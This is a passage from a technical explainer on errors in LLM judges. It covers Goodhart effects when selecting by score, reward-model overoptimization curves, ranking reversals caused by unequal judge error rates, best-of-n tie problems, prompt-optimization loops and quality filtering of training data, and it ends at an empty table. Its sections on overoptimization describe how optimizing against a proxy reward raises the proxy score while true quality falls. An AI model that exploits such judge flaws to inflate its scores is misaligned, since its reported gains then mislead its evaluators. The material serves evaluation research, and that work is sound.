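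Regressional error does not harm the target when the target and the error are normally distributed and independent, but it can harm it otherwise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) show how the result depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds cases in which the error depends on the target.

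| Target | Error | Expected target as the cut-off rises | Result by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite average, no upper limit | Independent, with tails thinner than any exponential (such as normal) | Grows without limit | Kwa and colleagues |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Independent, exponential | Rises, then stays level | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Finite average, much thinner upper tail than the error | Independent, subexponential (such as a power law) | Returns to the average of unselected items | Kwa and colleagues |
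| Normal, with more variance than the error | Normal, may be correlated with the target | Grows without limit | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Exponential | Power law, largest where the target is small | Falls to the minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| No lower limit | Zero on average and equally variable at every quality, but heavier-tailed for worse items | Falls without limit | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |

In the third row, "much thinner" means that, as t grows, the probability of a target above t, multiplied by t raised to some power greater than one, becomes negligible compared with the probability of an error above t.

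With normal errors, a very high score usually combines a good answer with a fairly large error, because one enormous error would be far rarer. With power-law errors, one enormous error is the more likely explanation, and it is unrelated to the answer's quality. Suppose the judge with a reliability of 0.36 also misreads one answer in 100, whatever its quality, and gives it a huge, arbitrary score. Any such answer wins, so choosing the highest score produces a true gain only when the group contains no misread answers. For a group of n answers, this multiplies the expected gain by 0.99ⁿ. The gain becomes 0.59 with four answers, 0.90 with 16, 0.74 with 64, 0.13 with 256 and practically zero with 1,000. A fault that affects 1% of answers would barely change an agreement rate.

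The point at which stricter selection starts to do harm varies widely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that keeping a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between score and target. With a correlation of 0.9, that threshold is about the top 48%. But the rule comes from cases with a bounded target and a heavier-tailed error, and it does not apply to normally distributed errors. In their example where both target and error follow power laws, the score and target became negatively correlated only among roughly the top one in four million items.

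The correlation among the selected items can be weak even when selection is working exactly as the formula predicts, a case that Majka and El-Mhamdi call "benign". The selected items have similar scores, so the noise is larger relative to the differences that remain. For example, for the judge with a reliability of 0.36, the correlation falls from 0.60 over all items to 0.29 within the top 10% and 0.23 within the top 1%.

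There is some evidence that actual scores have thin tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, a judge trained on AI feedback, and the scores looked approximately normal. But that sample is too small to show how one-in-a-million scores behave, and both models are old. Thin-tailed scores also only suggest thin-tailed errors, since nobody observed the target.

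Scores on a fixed scale cannot have extreme errors, but several answers can tie for the highest score, and the scores then give no basis for choosing among them. If a system generates answers until the judge in the running example accepts one, that answer will be right 87% of the time. Generating more answers will not raise this rate, because the judge gives all accepted answers the same score. On the harder tasks, the limit is 33%.

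### Errors that depend on the target

If target and error are jointly normal but correlated, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the slope in the selection formula becomes

slope = (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the target, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Selection lowers the target only if c is below −a. That cannot happen when the target varies more than the error, which they assume. In the example with a reliability of 0.36, the error varies more, and its correlation with the target would have to be below −0.75. Such a judge would tend to score bad answers above good ones, which even a small agreement study should reveal. Milder negative correlations are common and need not matter. They occur when a judge compresses the scale, as several of Sunkavalli's did, but compression alone leaves the order of the essays unchanged.

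More worrying are errors that look harmless on average. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the target is normal and the error averages zero at every level of quality. The judge is noisy only for answers within one standard deviation of the average and scores all others perfectly. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the noisy middle, so selection cannot find the excellent answers that the judge would have scored correctly. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the expected target as zero. It should be one standard deviation above average, because the best answers in the noisy range need the smallest errors to reach a given score.)

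The last row of the table shows a worse case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a judge whose errors have a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of quality, yet as the cut-off rises, the expected true quality of the answers that pass it falls without limit. The judge's only flaw is that extreme errors are more common for worse answers. Comparing the mean and variance of its errors on good and bad answers would not reveal this flaw.

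When errors depend on the target, a thinner error tail can be less safe. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, large errors occur with low target values, and the target falls to its minimum faster when the error's tail is thinner. They present it as a single constructed case, so it limits the general rule about tails without replacing it.

### A property the judge favors

Now add a content-dependent error to the judge with a reliability of 0.36:

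score = target + bonus × property + random error

The property is 1 for an answer that has it, such as a confident tone, and 0 otherwise. Suppose 20% of answers have it, it is unrelated to quality, and the bonus is one standard deviation of the target. Dividing one normal curve by another shows how the odds that an answer has the property depend on its score:

odds at a given score = overall odds × exp[bonus × (score − bonus/2) / variance]

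Here the score is measured relative to the average score of answers without the property, and the variance is the variance of scores within either group. Each additional point of score multiplies the odds that an answer has the property by e^0.36, or about 1.4. The property is present in 40% of best-of-16 winners and in 63% of winners chosen from 1,000 answers per prompt.

The bonus lowers the true gain only slightly, from 1.06 to 1.02 with 16 answers. So a user could see real improvement in quality while confident-sounding answers make up more and more of the output.

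Random error weakens selection for the judge's preference as well as for quality, so averaging it away would strengthen both. With no random error left, the true gain from choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers would be 1.58, and 56% of the winners would have the property.

Scoring the winners again removes the overstatement caused by random error but not the part caused by the bonus. Since 40% of winners and only 20% of all answers receive the bonus, the new scores would still overstate the gain by 0.20. A second judge with the same preference would not help either. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, describe the same problem for models that predict the results of policies. In their simulation of assigning refugees to cities, no assignment could raise expected employment above that of a random one, yet the standard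 method reported gains of about 60%. They also prove that large false gains can arise even if one model chooses the policy and a second model trained on separate data evaluates it, because both can have the same systematic bias.

### Answers outside the checked range

When a judge mistakenly rewards a property that an answer either has or lacks, the harm is limited because each chosen answer can have the property at most once, but length can keep increasing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of a judge trained on data in which longer answers are always better. The judge learns to reward length, and selection then favors answers so long that more length no longer improves them.

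Manheim and Garrabrant separate two versions of this extremal effect. In one, the judge has learned a relation that is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, and the error may be too small to notice in ordinary answers. In the other, the relation itself changes abruptly, so even a judge that is exactly right about ordinary answers is wrong beyond some point. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Bayesian shrinkage handles the regressional effect, but the extremal effect is harder to anticipate because the behavior changes sharply.

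A calibration sample rarely includes answers that score as high as the ones best-of-1,000 selects. Those typically come from about the top 0.1% of scores, and a random sample of 200 answers has an 82% chance of containing none from that range. Reliability measured on such a sample describes ordinary answers, so predicting the gain from best-of-1,000 requires extrapolating to much higher scores.

### The 2022 overoptimization curves

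Gao and colleagues were the first to carefully measure how the target changes as selection gets harder. Having people label all the answers would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter model, the "gold" reward model, in place of people. A reward model is an LLM judge trained on comparisons to predict which of two answers a person or another model would prefer. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of those pairs to train smaller judges, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the proxies' scores with best-of-n and reinforcement learning and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

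They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which compares the optimized policy with the starting model. It is the average, over texts the policy writes, of the logarithm of how much more likely the policy is to write them than the starting model. For best-of-n they used log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and about 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

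- best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. The gold score rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. Larger proxies had a smaller β and a higher peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction up to n = 60,000.

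If independent normal noise were the only problem, both scores would rise in nearly straight lines when plotted against d, with the gold score on the flatter one. This is because the expected highest of n normal draws grows roughly with the square root of log n, and so does d. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the gap between the initial slopes to regressional effects and most of the later decline in the gold score to extremal ones. The flatter slope fits the selection formula well, but they inferred the cause of the decline without examining which answers the proxies had overrated.

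Later studies found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that it occurs with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of true and proxy rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. When GPT-4's preferences were the target, the reinforcement learning formula fitted these results too, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not remove the decline, so length cannot fully explain it.

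Kwa and colleagues argue that the decline in the 2022 experiments came from errors that depended on the target. The reward models they examined seemed to have thin tails, and the target would have kept rising if thin-tailed errors had been independent of it. They acknowledge that the 2022 models may have had heavier tails.

The curves left open how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave higher gold scores but could not describe the relation as neatly as for model size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit for an idealized case in which the targets of different answers are independent and normal:

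true gain ≤ SD of target × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all answers that suit a prompt. When choosing among 16 answers, K alone limits the gain to 1.92 standard deviations, and a perfect judge achieves 1.77. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the limit without more comparisons. Each further gain requires a much larger dataset because the limit depends on M only through its logarithm. The theorem explains why the gain has a ceiling but not why it falls after its peak.

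To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, against 57.1% for M itself. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, and the test could not distinguish between the two logarithmic forms for that proxy. For the larger proxies trained on noise-free labels, the square root fitted significantly better. The slow growth is therefore well supported, though its exact form is less certain. The slow growth also persisted when the researchers added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

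Both experiments used a model's score as the target. If the gold model overrates confident answers, a proxy that learns to do the same will seem more accurate than it is, so the decline could start earlier when people judge the answers.

Many training methods limit or penalize KL divergence from the starting model to keep the policy in the range where the judge works. Whether this protection works also depends on the tails of the score distribution. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the scores of the starting model's answers have a heavy upper tail, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily small KL divergence. That policy behaves almost exactly like the starting model but produces answers with enormous scores slightly more often. If those scores come from error and the target itself has a thin tail, the policy's average target value stays close to the starting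 model's.

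## Ranking models and picking the best of several answers

Ranking models also involves picking the highest score, but each score is an average over many tasks instead of a score for a single answer. Averaging removes most of the random error, so whether the ranking is right depends largely on whether the judge makes the same systematic errors on every model.

### How unequal error rates reverse a ranking

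If a judge has the same error rates on two models, it shrinks the gap between their scores but keeps their order, as long as J is positive. Unequal error rates can reverse the order. Suppose model A is right on 70% of tasks and model B on 66%. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers from either model, but it accepts 10% of A's wrong answers and 25% of B's. It then accepts 66% of A's answers and 67.9% of B's, so it ranks B above A.

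| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 0.90 × 70% = 63.0% | 0.90 × 66% = 59.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0.10 × 30% = 3.0% | 0.25 × 34% = 8.5% |
| Measured accuracy | 66.0% | 67.9% |

B now leads by two points. The order reverses as soon as the judge accepts more than about 19% of B's wrong answers.

Detecting this problem takes far fewer human labels than ranking the models by hand. Labeling roughly 300 answers per model yields about 100 wrong answers from each, which is enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 25%. Telling 70% from 66% with human labels alone would take about 2,100 labels per model.

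A judge's error rates can differ between models because it shares more mistakes with some than with others. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers as the key for marking other models on multiple-choice questions. This judge accepts a wrong answer if it made the same mistake, and it rejects every right answer to a question it got wrong. A copy of the judge would score 100%, while a perfect model would score no higher than the judge's own accuracy. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and understated that of stronger ones. On one set of 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. A judge given a reference answer should be less affected by shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues recommend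 measuring error rates separately for each pair of judge and model.

Recent judges can still produce very different rankings. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges re-judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. They used Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, to compare the resulting rankings with the one from human votes. They also looked at 23 pairs of models with a statistically significant winner in the human votes.

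| Judge | Kendall's τ | Model pairs in the opposite order (of 36) | Significant verdicts on the 23 pairs | Of these, same winner as the human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | 14 | 7 |

The two cheaper judges at the top matched the taste of Arena users better than the larger Claude models did, but that does not make their verdicts more correct. With only nine models, random disagreements could have produced each of these τ values. But the judges' disagreements with the voters varied with which company made the model. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favored models from their own companies more than the voters did, and Luna strongly favored Anthropic's.

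Evaluators without human labels often check a result by repeating it with a second judge. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one they both got wrong, so the check caught no errors. Haiku and Luna reached the same significant conclusion on only eight pairs, and seven of those were right. Requiring both judges to agree screened out most of Luna's mistakes but left 15 pairs without a conclusion. Without human labels, an evaluator cannot tell whether a second judge is screening out the first judge's mistakes or repeating them.

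### What the scores alone can establish

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, worked out when a judge's scores determine the true ranking without human labels. For yes/no scores, a positive J and the same error rates on every model are enough. The model with more accepted answers is then the more accurate one, although the true accuracies remain unknown. If judges are consistent on every model except themselves, two judges and four models are enough to determine the ranking.

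With three or more score levels, equal error rates no longer guarantee a correct ranking, even with unlimited data. Suppose a judge scores two models on a scale from 1 to 3.

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Model D | 40% | 10% | 50% | 2.1 |

If the judge makes no errors, D is better. But a judge that gave a 1 to a quarter of the answers that deserve a 2, and made no other errors, could produce the same scores. In that case, 80% of C's answers deserve a 2 and the rest a 3. C's true average is then 2.2, which is higher than D's 2.13.

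A calibration sample can settle the question by showing which errors the judge makes. When there is no such sample, Vossler and colleagues use Bayesian methods to see how the ranking changes under different assumptions about the judge. If two models' score distributions are far enough apart, their order may be the same under every plausible assumption.

The usual way to turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and sets the log-odds that one beats another equal to the difference between their strengths. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a parameter for each judge that measures how sharply its verdicts respond to differences in strength. The method estimates this parameter from the comparisons alone, and it ranked texts more accurately than plain averaging over judges.

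Such a model can reduce the influence of a judge that often picks the first answer, because the judge looks insensitive to quality even if its verdicts would be informative after a correction for position. *OSCAR* (2026) therefore adds terms for position, answer length and the judge's own model family. On MT-Bench, the ranking without the position term put claude-v1 first, whereas the corrected ranking put GPT-4 first, as human votes did. Neither method can correct a preference that every judge shares unless it includes a term for that preference.

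Even a very stable ranking may not measure what the judge's instructions describe. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. Four judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The five scores left 26% of the variance in the verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and up to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. For most pairs of criteria, the scores correlated above 0.93, so the judges barely distinguished between those criteria. Yet after the verdicts were converted into Elo-style ratings, as is usual for the benchmark, the criteria explained nearly all the variance.

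Feuer and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks can produce confident rankings that are largely noise, but their results support only the narrower claim that stable ratings are not evidence that the benchmark measures the five named qualities. The unexplained part of the judge's scores may arise because the judge weighs the criteria differently from question to question or responds to something outside the rubric, and neither is random. If the unexplained part were random, averaging over 500 questions would remove most of it, and the orderly ratings would be legitimate. Consistent preferences outside the rubric would remain after averaging and could make the ratings stable too.

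### Agreement within a prompt

Best-of-n selection requires a judge that can tell apart answers to the same prompt. In a study by Landesberg, GPT-5 scored four answers from 0 to 100 for each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. The answers came from two Llama models, and Landesberg compared the judge's picks with reference scores supplied with the data. The main measure was recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge's picks achieved. Recovery was 21%, and the judge picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance.

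The overall correlation of 0.47 gave little warning of this. Any score can be split into the average for its prompt and a deviation from that average, and the overall correlation then has two parts:

overall r = (r between prompts) × √(B₁ × B₂) + (r within prompts) × √(W₁ × W₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the shares of variance between prompts for the judge's scores and the reference scores, and W₁ and W₂ are the shares within prompts. B₁ was 74% and B₂ was 81%, so W₁ was 26% and W₂ was 19%. The within-prompt correlation was 0.27, so the second part is 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts got good answers. Replacing each of the judge's scores with its average for that prompt would raise the overall correlation slightly, to about 0.48, but the scores could then no longer be used to choose between answers to the same prompt.

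Adjusting the judge's scores to match the reference scale does not help either. Across five judges, an adjustment that kept the scores in the same order raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but barely changed recovery.

Some judges do much better. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 69%, while Llama-3.3-70B had 0.23 and 19%. The results also depend on which answers are in the test. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each of the 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, although it was no better than before at separating similar answers.

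A realistic test uses several answers from the model that the system will run. Landesberg ran a test like this on 24 prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini judging four answers per prompt from one Llama model. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2%. The recovery figure is very uncertain because there were so few prompts.

### Ties, and scoring against comparing

Much of the loss in the main study came from ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, and it gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. If four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and all receive the same score, the system has to pick one at random. Its pick is worth 0.74 on average, which is 0.16 less than the best answer.

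Landesberg then took 7,000 pairs of answers and asked the judge directly which was better. Compared with separate scores for the same pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The new verdicts were far better than guesses. Where the separate scores had tied but the reference had a preference, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. (The pairs included 500 with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which made the task easier.)

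With four answers, the evidence for pairwise judging is mixed. On 3,741 prompts, combining the available comparisons raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost every prompt lacked some of the six possible comparisons. When Landesberg ran all six, pairwise judging did worse than separate scores and used more than twice as many tokens. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3% for pairwise judging and 26.2% for separate scores. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 68.6% and 79.8%. These tests are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far above the 21% in the main study that the two almost certainly did not measure the same thing. Anyone planning to use pairwise judging for best-of-n should test it with the intended number of answers.

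Pairwise judging can also hide ties. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had several models judge which of two texts was more relevant to a search query. Swapping the order of the texts reversed about 24% to 45% of the verdicts, depending on the model, and reversals were more common when the texts were close in relevance. If two texts are tied, a judge that sees them only once will usually still name a winner, but the order decides which one. Asking in both orders exposes the problem but doubles the number of calls. Comparing every pair among 16 answers in both orders takes 240 calls, while scoring each answer separately takes 16.

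A way to break ties with less computation is to average the judge's possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, did this instead of taking only the most likely score. Two answers whose most likely score is 5 might then get 3.8 and 3.3. On RewardBench, which contains pairs of answers where one is known to be better, this raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Comparing the two answers directly was even more accurate for GPT-4o, at 90.5%, but no pairwise format reached 79.3% for the Llama model. A small judge may therefore do better scoring answers one at a time. The method requires access to the judge's token probabilities.

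Repeated scoring doesn't require that access, but it helped less. In another of Landesberg's tests, on 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised the share of correct picks only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two answers when their scores were close achieved most of this gain with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

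### Selecting again and again

Some systems improve themselves by repeatedly proposing new versions of their own instructions, scoring them on a small set of tasks and keeping the best one if it beats the current version. Hu and Tang ran such loops for up to 20 rounds, with four proposals per round, on tasks such as sorting questions by type and solving math word problems. A program checked the answers against a key, so the noise came from the small number of tasks, not from a judge. They also tested the final instructions on 600 other tasks.

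The final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on the other tasks when 16 tasks were used for selection, and 1 to 5 points above it when 256 were used. The larger set also led to better instructions for sorting questions, raising the smaller model's gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but it made no clear difference for the math problems.

Part of the difficulty is that most proposals are harmful. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of proposals improved on the current version. A small measured gain is then more likely to be luck, which suggests demanding a larger one. If μ is the average true effect of a proposal, it follows from the selection formula that the expected true gain is positive only if the measured gain exceeds

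threshold = −μ × (variance of noise / variance of true effects)

Suppose proposals lower accuracy by 4 points on average, and their true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points. If the noise variance is 0.1 divided by the number of tasks, which is within the range Hu and Tang observed, a proposal should score about 16 points higher than the current version on 16 tasks before replacing it, but only one point higher on 256 tasks. This threshold assumes that the proposals' errors are independent and that each round uses fresh tasks. Hu and Tang also derived a version for proposals that share an error because they are all compared with the same current version.

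In complete runs, none of the stricter rules tested reliably beat greedy acceptance, which keeps any version that scores higher. With 16 tasks, a rule calibrated on a pilot study ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (95% interval from 4.3 below to 0.1 above). Choosing a version on half the tasks and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below. Requiring a statistically significant gain lowered scores by 7.4 points for one model and 12.3 for another when they sorted questions.

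Reusing the tasks may explain this. The current version was selected partly through luck on those 16 tasks, so a new version has to beat an inflated score, which already acts as a threshold. Gains that loops accepted in later rounds were less overstated than the formula for fresh tasks predicts, which is consistent with this explanation, but Hu and Tang did not test it directly.

Using a judge to score the answers would add its errors to this noise. Random errors would make measured gains less reliable and raise the threshold. A bias toward confident answers would be more harmful, because the loop could keep adding instructions that produce them. Testing on new tasks would not reveal the problem if the same judge scored those answers too.

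Hu and Tang recommend scoring the first and current versions on tasks that the loop never uses for selection. Using 64 such tasks removed the average overstatement of the gain and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. If the loop uses a judge's scores for selection, people would need to label the 128 answers that the two versions give on these tasks.

### Luck at the top of a leaderboard

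The top-ranked model has probably been lucky in which tasks the benchmark includes, even if every answer was scored correctly. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much this luck raises its score. For a benchmark with 500 tasks, they draw about 270 at random with replacement, rank the models on those tasks, and compare the winner's score on the draw with its score on the whole benchmark. They average this difference over 5,000 draws and scale it to the full number of tasks. The draws are smaller than the benchmark because the observed gaps between close models are partly noise, and using full-size draws would mean assuming those gaps are real.

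The same draws show which ranks each model could plausibly hold. Models whose ranges share at least one rank form a tier.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected | Models in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (judge-scored) | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 77.3 | 3 |
| WildBench (judge-scored) | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |
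| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |

The record score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. To check the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction cut the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

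The corrections for the two judge-scored benchmarks are small, but they account only for chance in which tasks were included. The method takes the judge's verdicts as given, so it ignores both noise between reruns and any preference the judge has for one model's style. The two-model tier on WildBench therefore shows that the judge clearly scores those models highest, but not that they are the best.

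Tuning each model's prompt before the comparison adds another round of selection. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Yang Xu, Jiefu Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for 11 models on math and law questions from MMLU-Pro. On the questions used to choose it, the winning prompt scored an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. Some of that excess is the real benefit of picking a good prompt, because the reference is a weighted average of all the shortlisted prompts' accuracy, and the weights barely favor the better ones. When they repeatedly chose a prompt on some of the questions and scored it on the rest, the results were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's score. This gap is probably closer to the true overstatement. It can still matter, since tuning changed many of the models' accuracy by about a point or less.

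### Figures to report

Someone who publishes a ranking based on judge scores should report:

- the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate on each model, with intervals and the number of human labels behind them
- an interval for the gap between neighboring models, and the tiers that the data can separate
- the ranking from a judge made by another company, and for pairwise verdicts the share that flip when the answers swap places
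- how many models and prompts the evaluator tried, and the winner's score on tasks that played no part in choosing it

For best-of-n, the report needs recovery, the within-prompt correlation and the tie rate, all measured with the same model and the same number of answers per prompt as in actual use. If there is money for only one check, the best choice for a ranking is the error rates per model, because unequal rates can reverse the order no matter how many tasks the benchmark has. For best-of-n, the best choice is recovery, because it directly measures how much the judge's choices improve on picking at random.

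## Filtering training data by judge score

Filtering training data requires scoring far more text than ranking does. FineWeb, a public collection of English web pages, contains 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and running a large model over all of them would cost too much. Developers therefore have an LLM score a sample of pages, train a small classifier to predict those scores, and keep the pages whose predicted score reaches a threshold. Each of the three steps in this method, called classifier-based quality filtering, can add error.

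### From a sample of scores to a filter

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used this method to create FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb. Llama-3-70B rated 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5, adding a point for each criterion a page met. The first source of error is the criteria. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that LLMs scored inconsistently when asked about "text quality" in general, so its researchers switched to narrower questions. Narrower questions have a drawback too, because a page can be useful for training without being educational.

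The small classifier was trained on 410,000 of the scores. On the other 50,000, it reached an F1 score of 82% at a threshold of 3, but this measures agreement with Llama's scores, which may themselves be wrong. If the classifier's mistakes depend only on the LLM's verdict, the filter's Youden index (J) is the product of the LLM's J and the classifier's J. For example, an LLM with a J of 0.70 and a classifier that reproduces its verdicts with a J of 0.80 make a filter with a J of 0.56.

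That can be too pessimistic, because a classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of scores averages out some of the LLM's random errors, though not its consistent ones. Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, tested small classifiers on 511 human-rated documents translated into 35 languages. The classifiers' rankings matched the human ratings slightly better than did those of the LLMs they had learned from, partly because the classifiers used a finer scale.

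Small classifiers also develop biases of their own. Some are trained on a reference set instead of LLM scores. For *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), researchers trained such classifiers on 200,000 reference texts and 200,000 negative examples. They suspected that repeated menus and notices on web pages could distract a classifier from the main text. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found that a classifier of this type assigned many well-written, informative texts a near-zero probability of being high quality. The classifier may have learned to treat news articles, and anything else not written as questions and answers, as low quality.

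Penedo and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 by comparing models trained on data filtered at several thresholds. The threshold is strict. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 8.3% of FineWeb's tokens from before 2022 and 9.7% of later tokens meet it.

### How much of the filtered data is good

Suppose that 10% of documents are good and that a filter has the error rates of the judge in the running example. As on the harder tasks, where 10% of answers were correct, it accepts 27% of everything, and only a third of what it accepts is good. The general relation is

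odds of good among accepted = odds of good overall × sensitivity / false-positive rate

Here the odds that a document is good rise from 1:9 to 1:2. Perfect sensitivity would raise the good share only from 33% to 36%. To make 80% of the filtered data good at the current sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 20% to 2.5%. Human labels for 200 randomly chosen documents that passed the filter would estimate the good share to within about 6.5 percentage points.

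Requiring several classifiers to agree can lower the false-positive rate. If a second filter had the same error rates and made independent errors, 69% of the documents that passed both would be good, but the two filters together would discard 19% of the good documents, compared with 10% for one filter. Ali and colleagues require three classifiers to agree, but all three use the same embeddings (numerical summaries of a text, which the classifiers take as input), so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

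A filter that lets through this much bad text can still be worth using, because it has more than tripled the share of good documents and removed 80% of the bad ones. The bad documents that remain mostly waste some computation, unless they are harmful.

Filtering mistakes do more harm when the aim is to keep a model from learning something. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text, token by token, so that models would not learn medicine. They flipped some of the classifier's labels at random to test the effect of errors. The first few errors made the filter much less effective, and further errors mattered less. Removing more text partly made up for a poor classifier, but also removed text they wanted to keep. The models were small, with at most 521 million parameters in the label-noise tests.

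### How a favored style takes over

When a judge's errors depend on content, the filter lets in more of one kind of bad document, rather than the mixture that random errors let in. Suppose 10% of documents have a style that is unrelated to quality but raises the judge's score by one standard deviation. If scores are otherwise normally distributed, the style's share of the filtered data depends on how strict the filter is.

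| Documents kept | Share of kept documents in the favored style |
|---|---|
| Top 50% | 16% |
| Top 10% | 33% |
| Top 5% | 40% |
| Top 1% | 56% |

When the filter keeps the top 5%, the threshold is 1.84 standard deviations above the average score for ordinary documents. A document in the favored style needs to score only 0.84 standard deviations above that average before its bonus, so about 20% of such documents pass, compared with 3.3% of the others. A stricter threshold, the obvious response to low precision, makes the favored style even more overrepresented among the documents kept.

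### Rewriting pages in Wikipedia's style

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* tested whether real filters have such a preference. The model Qwen 2.5 72B rewrote 100,000 random FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact, add none, and stay within 10% of the original length. Three published classifiers then scored both versions.

| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Documents that newly pass a threshold of 3 |
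|---|---|---|---|
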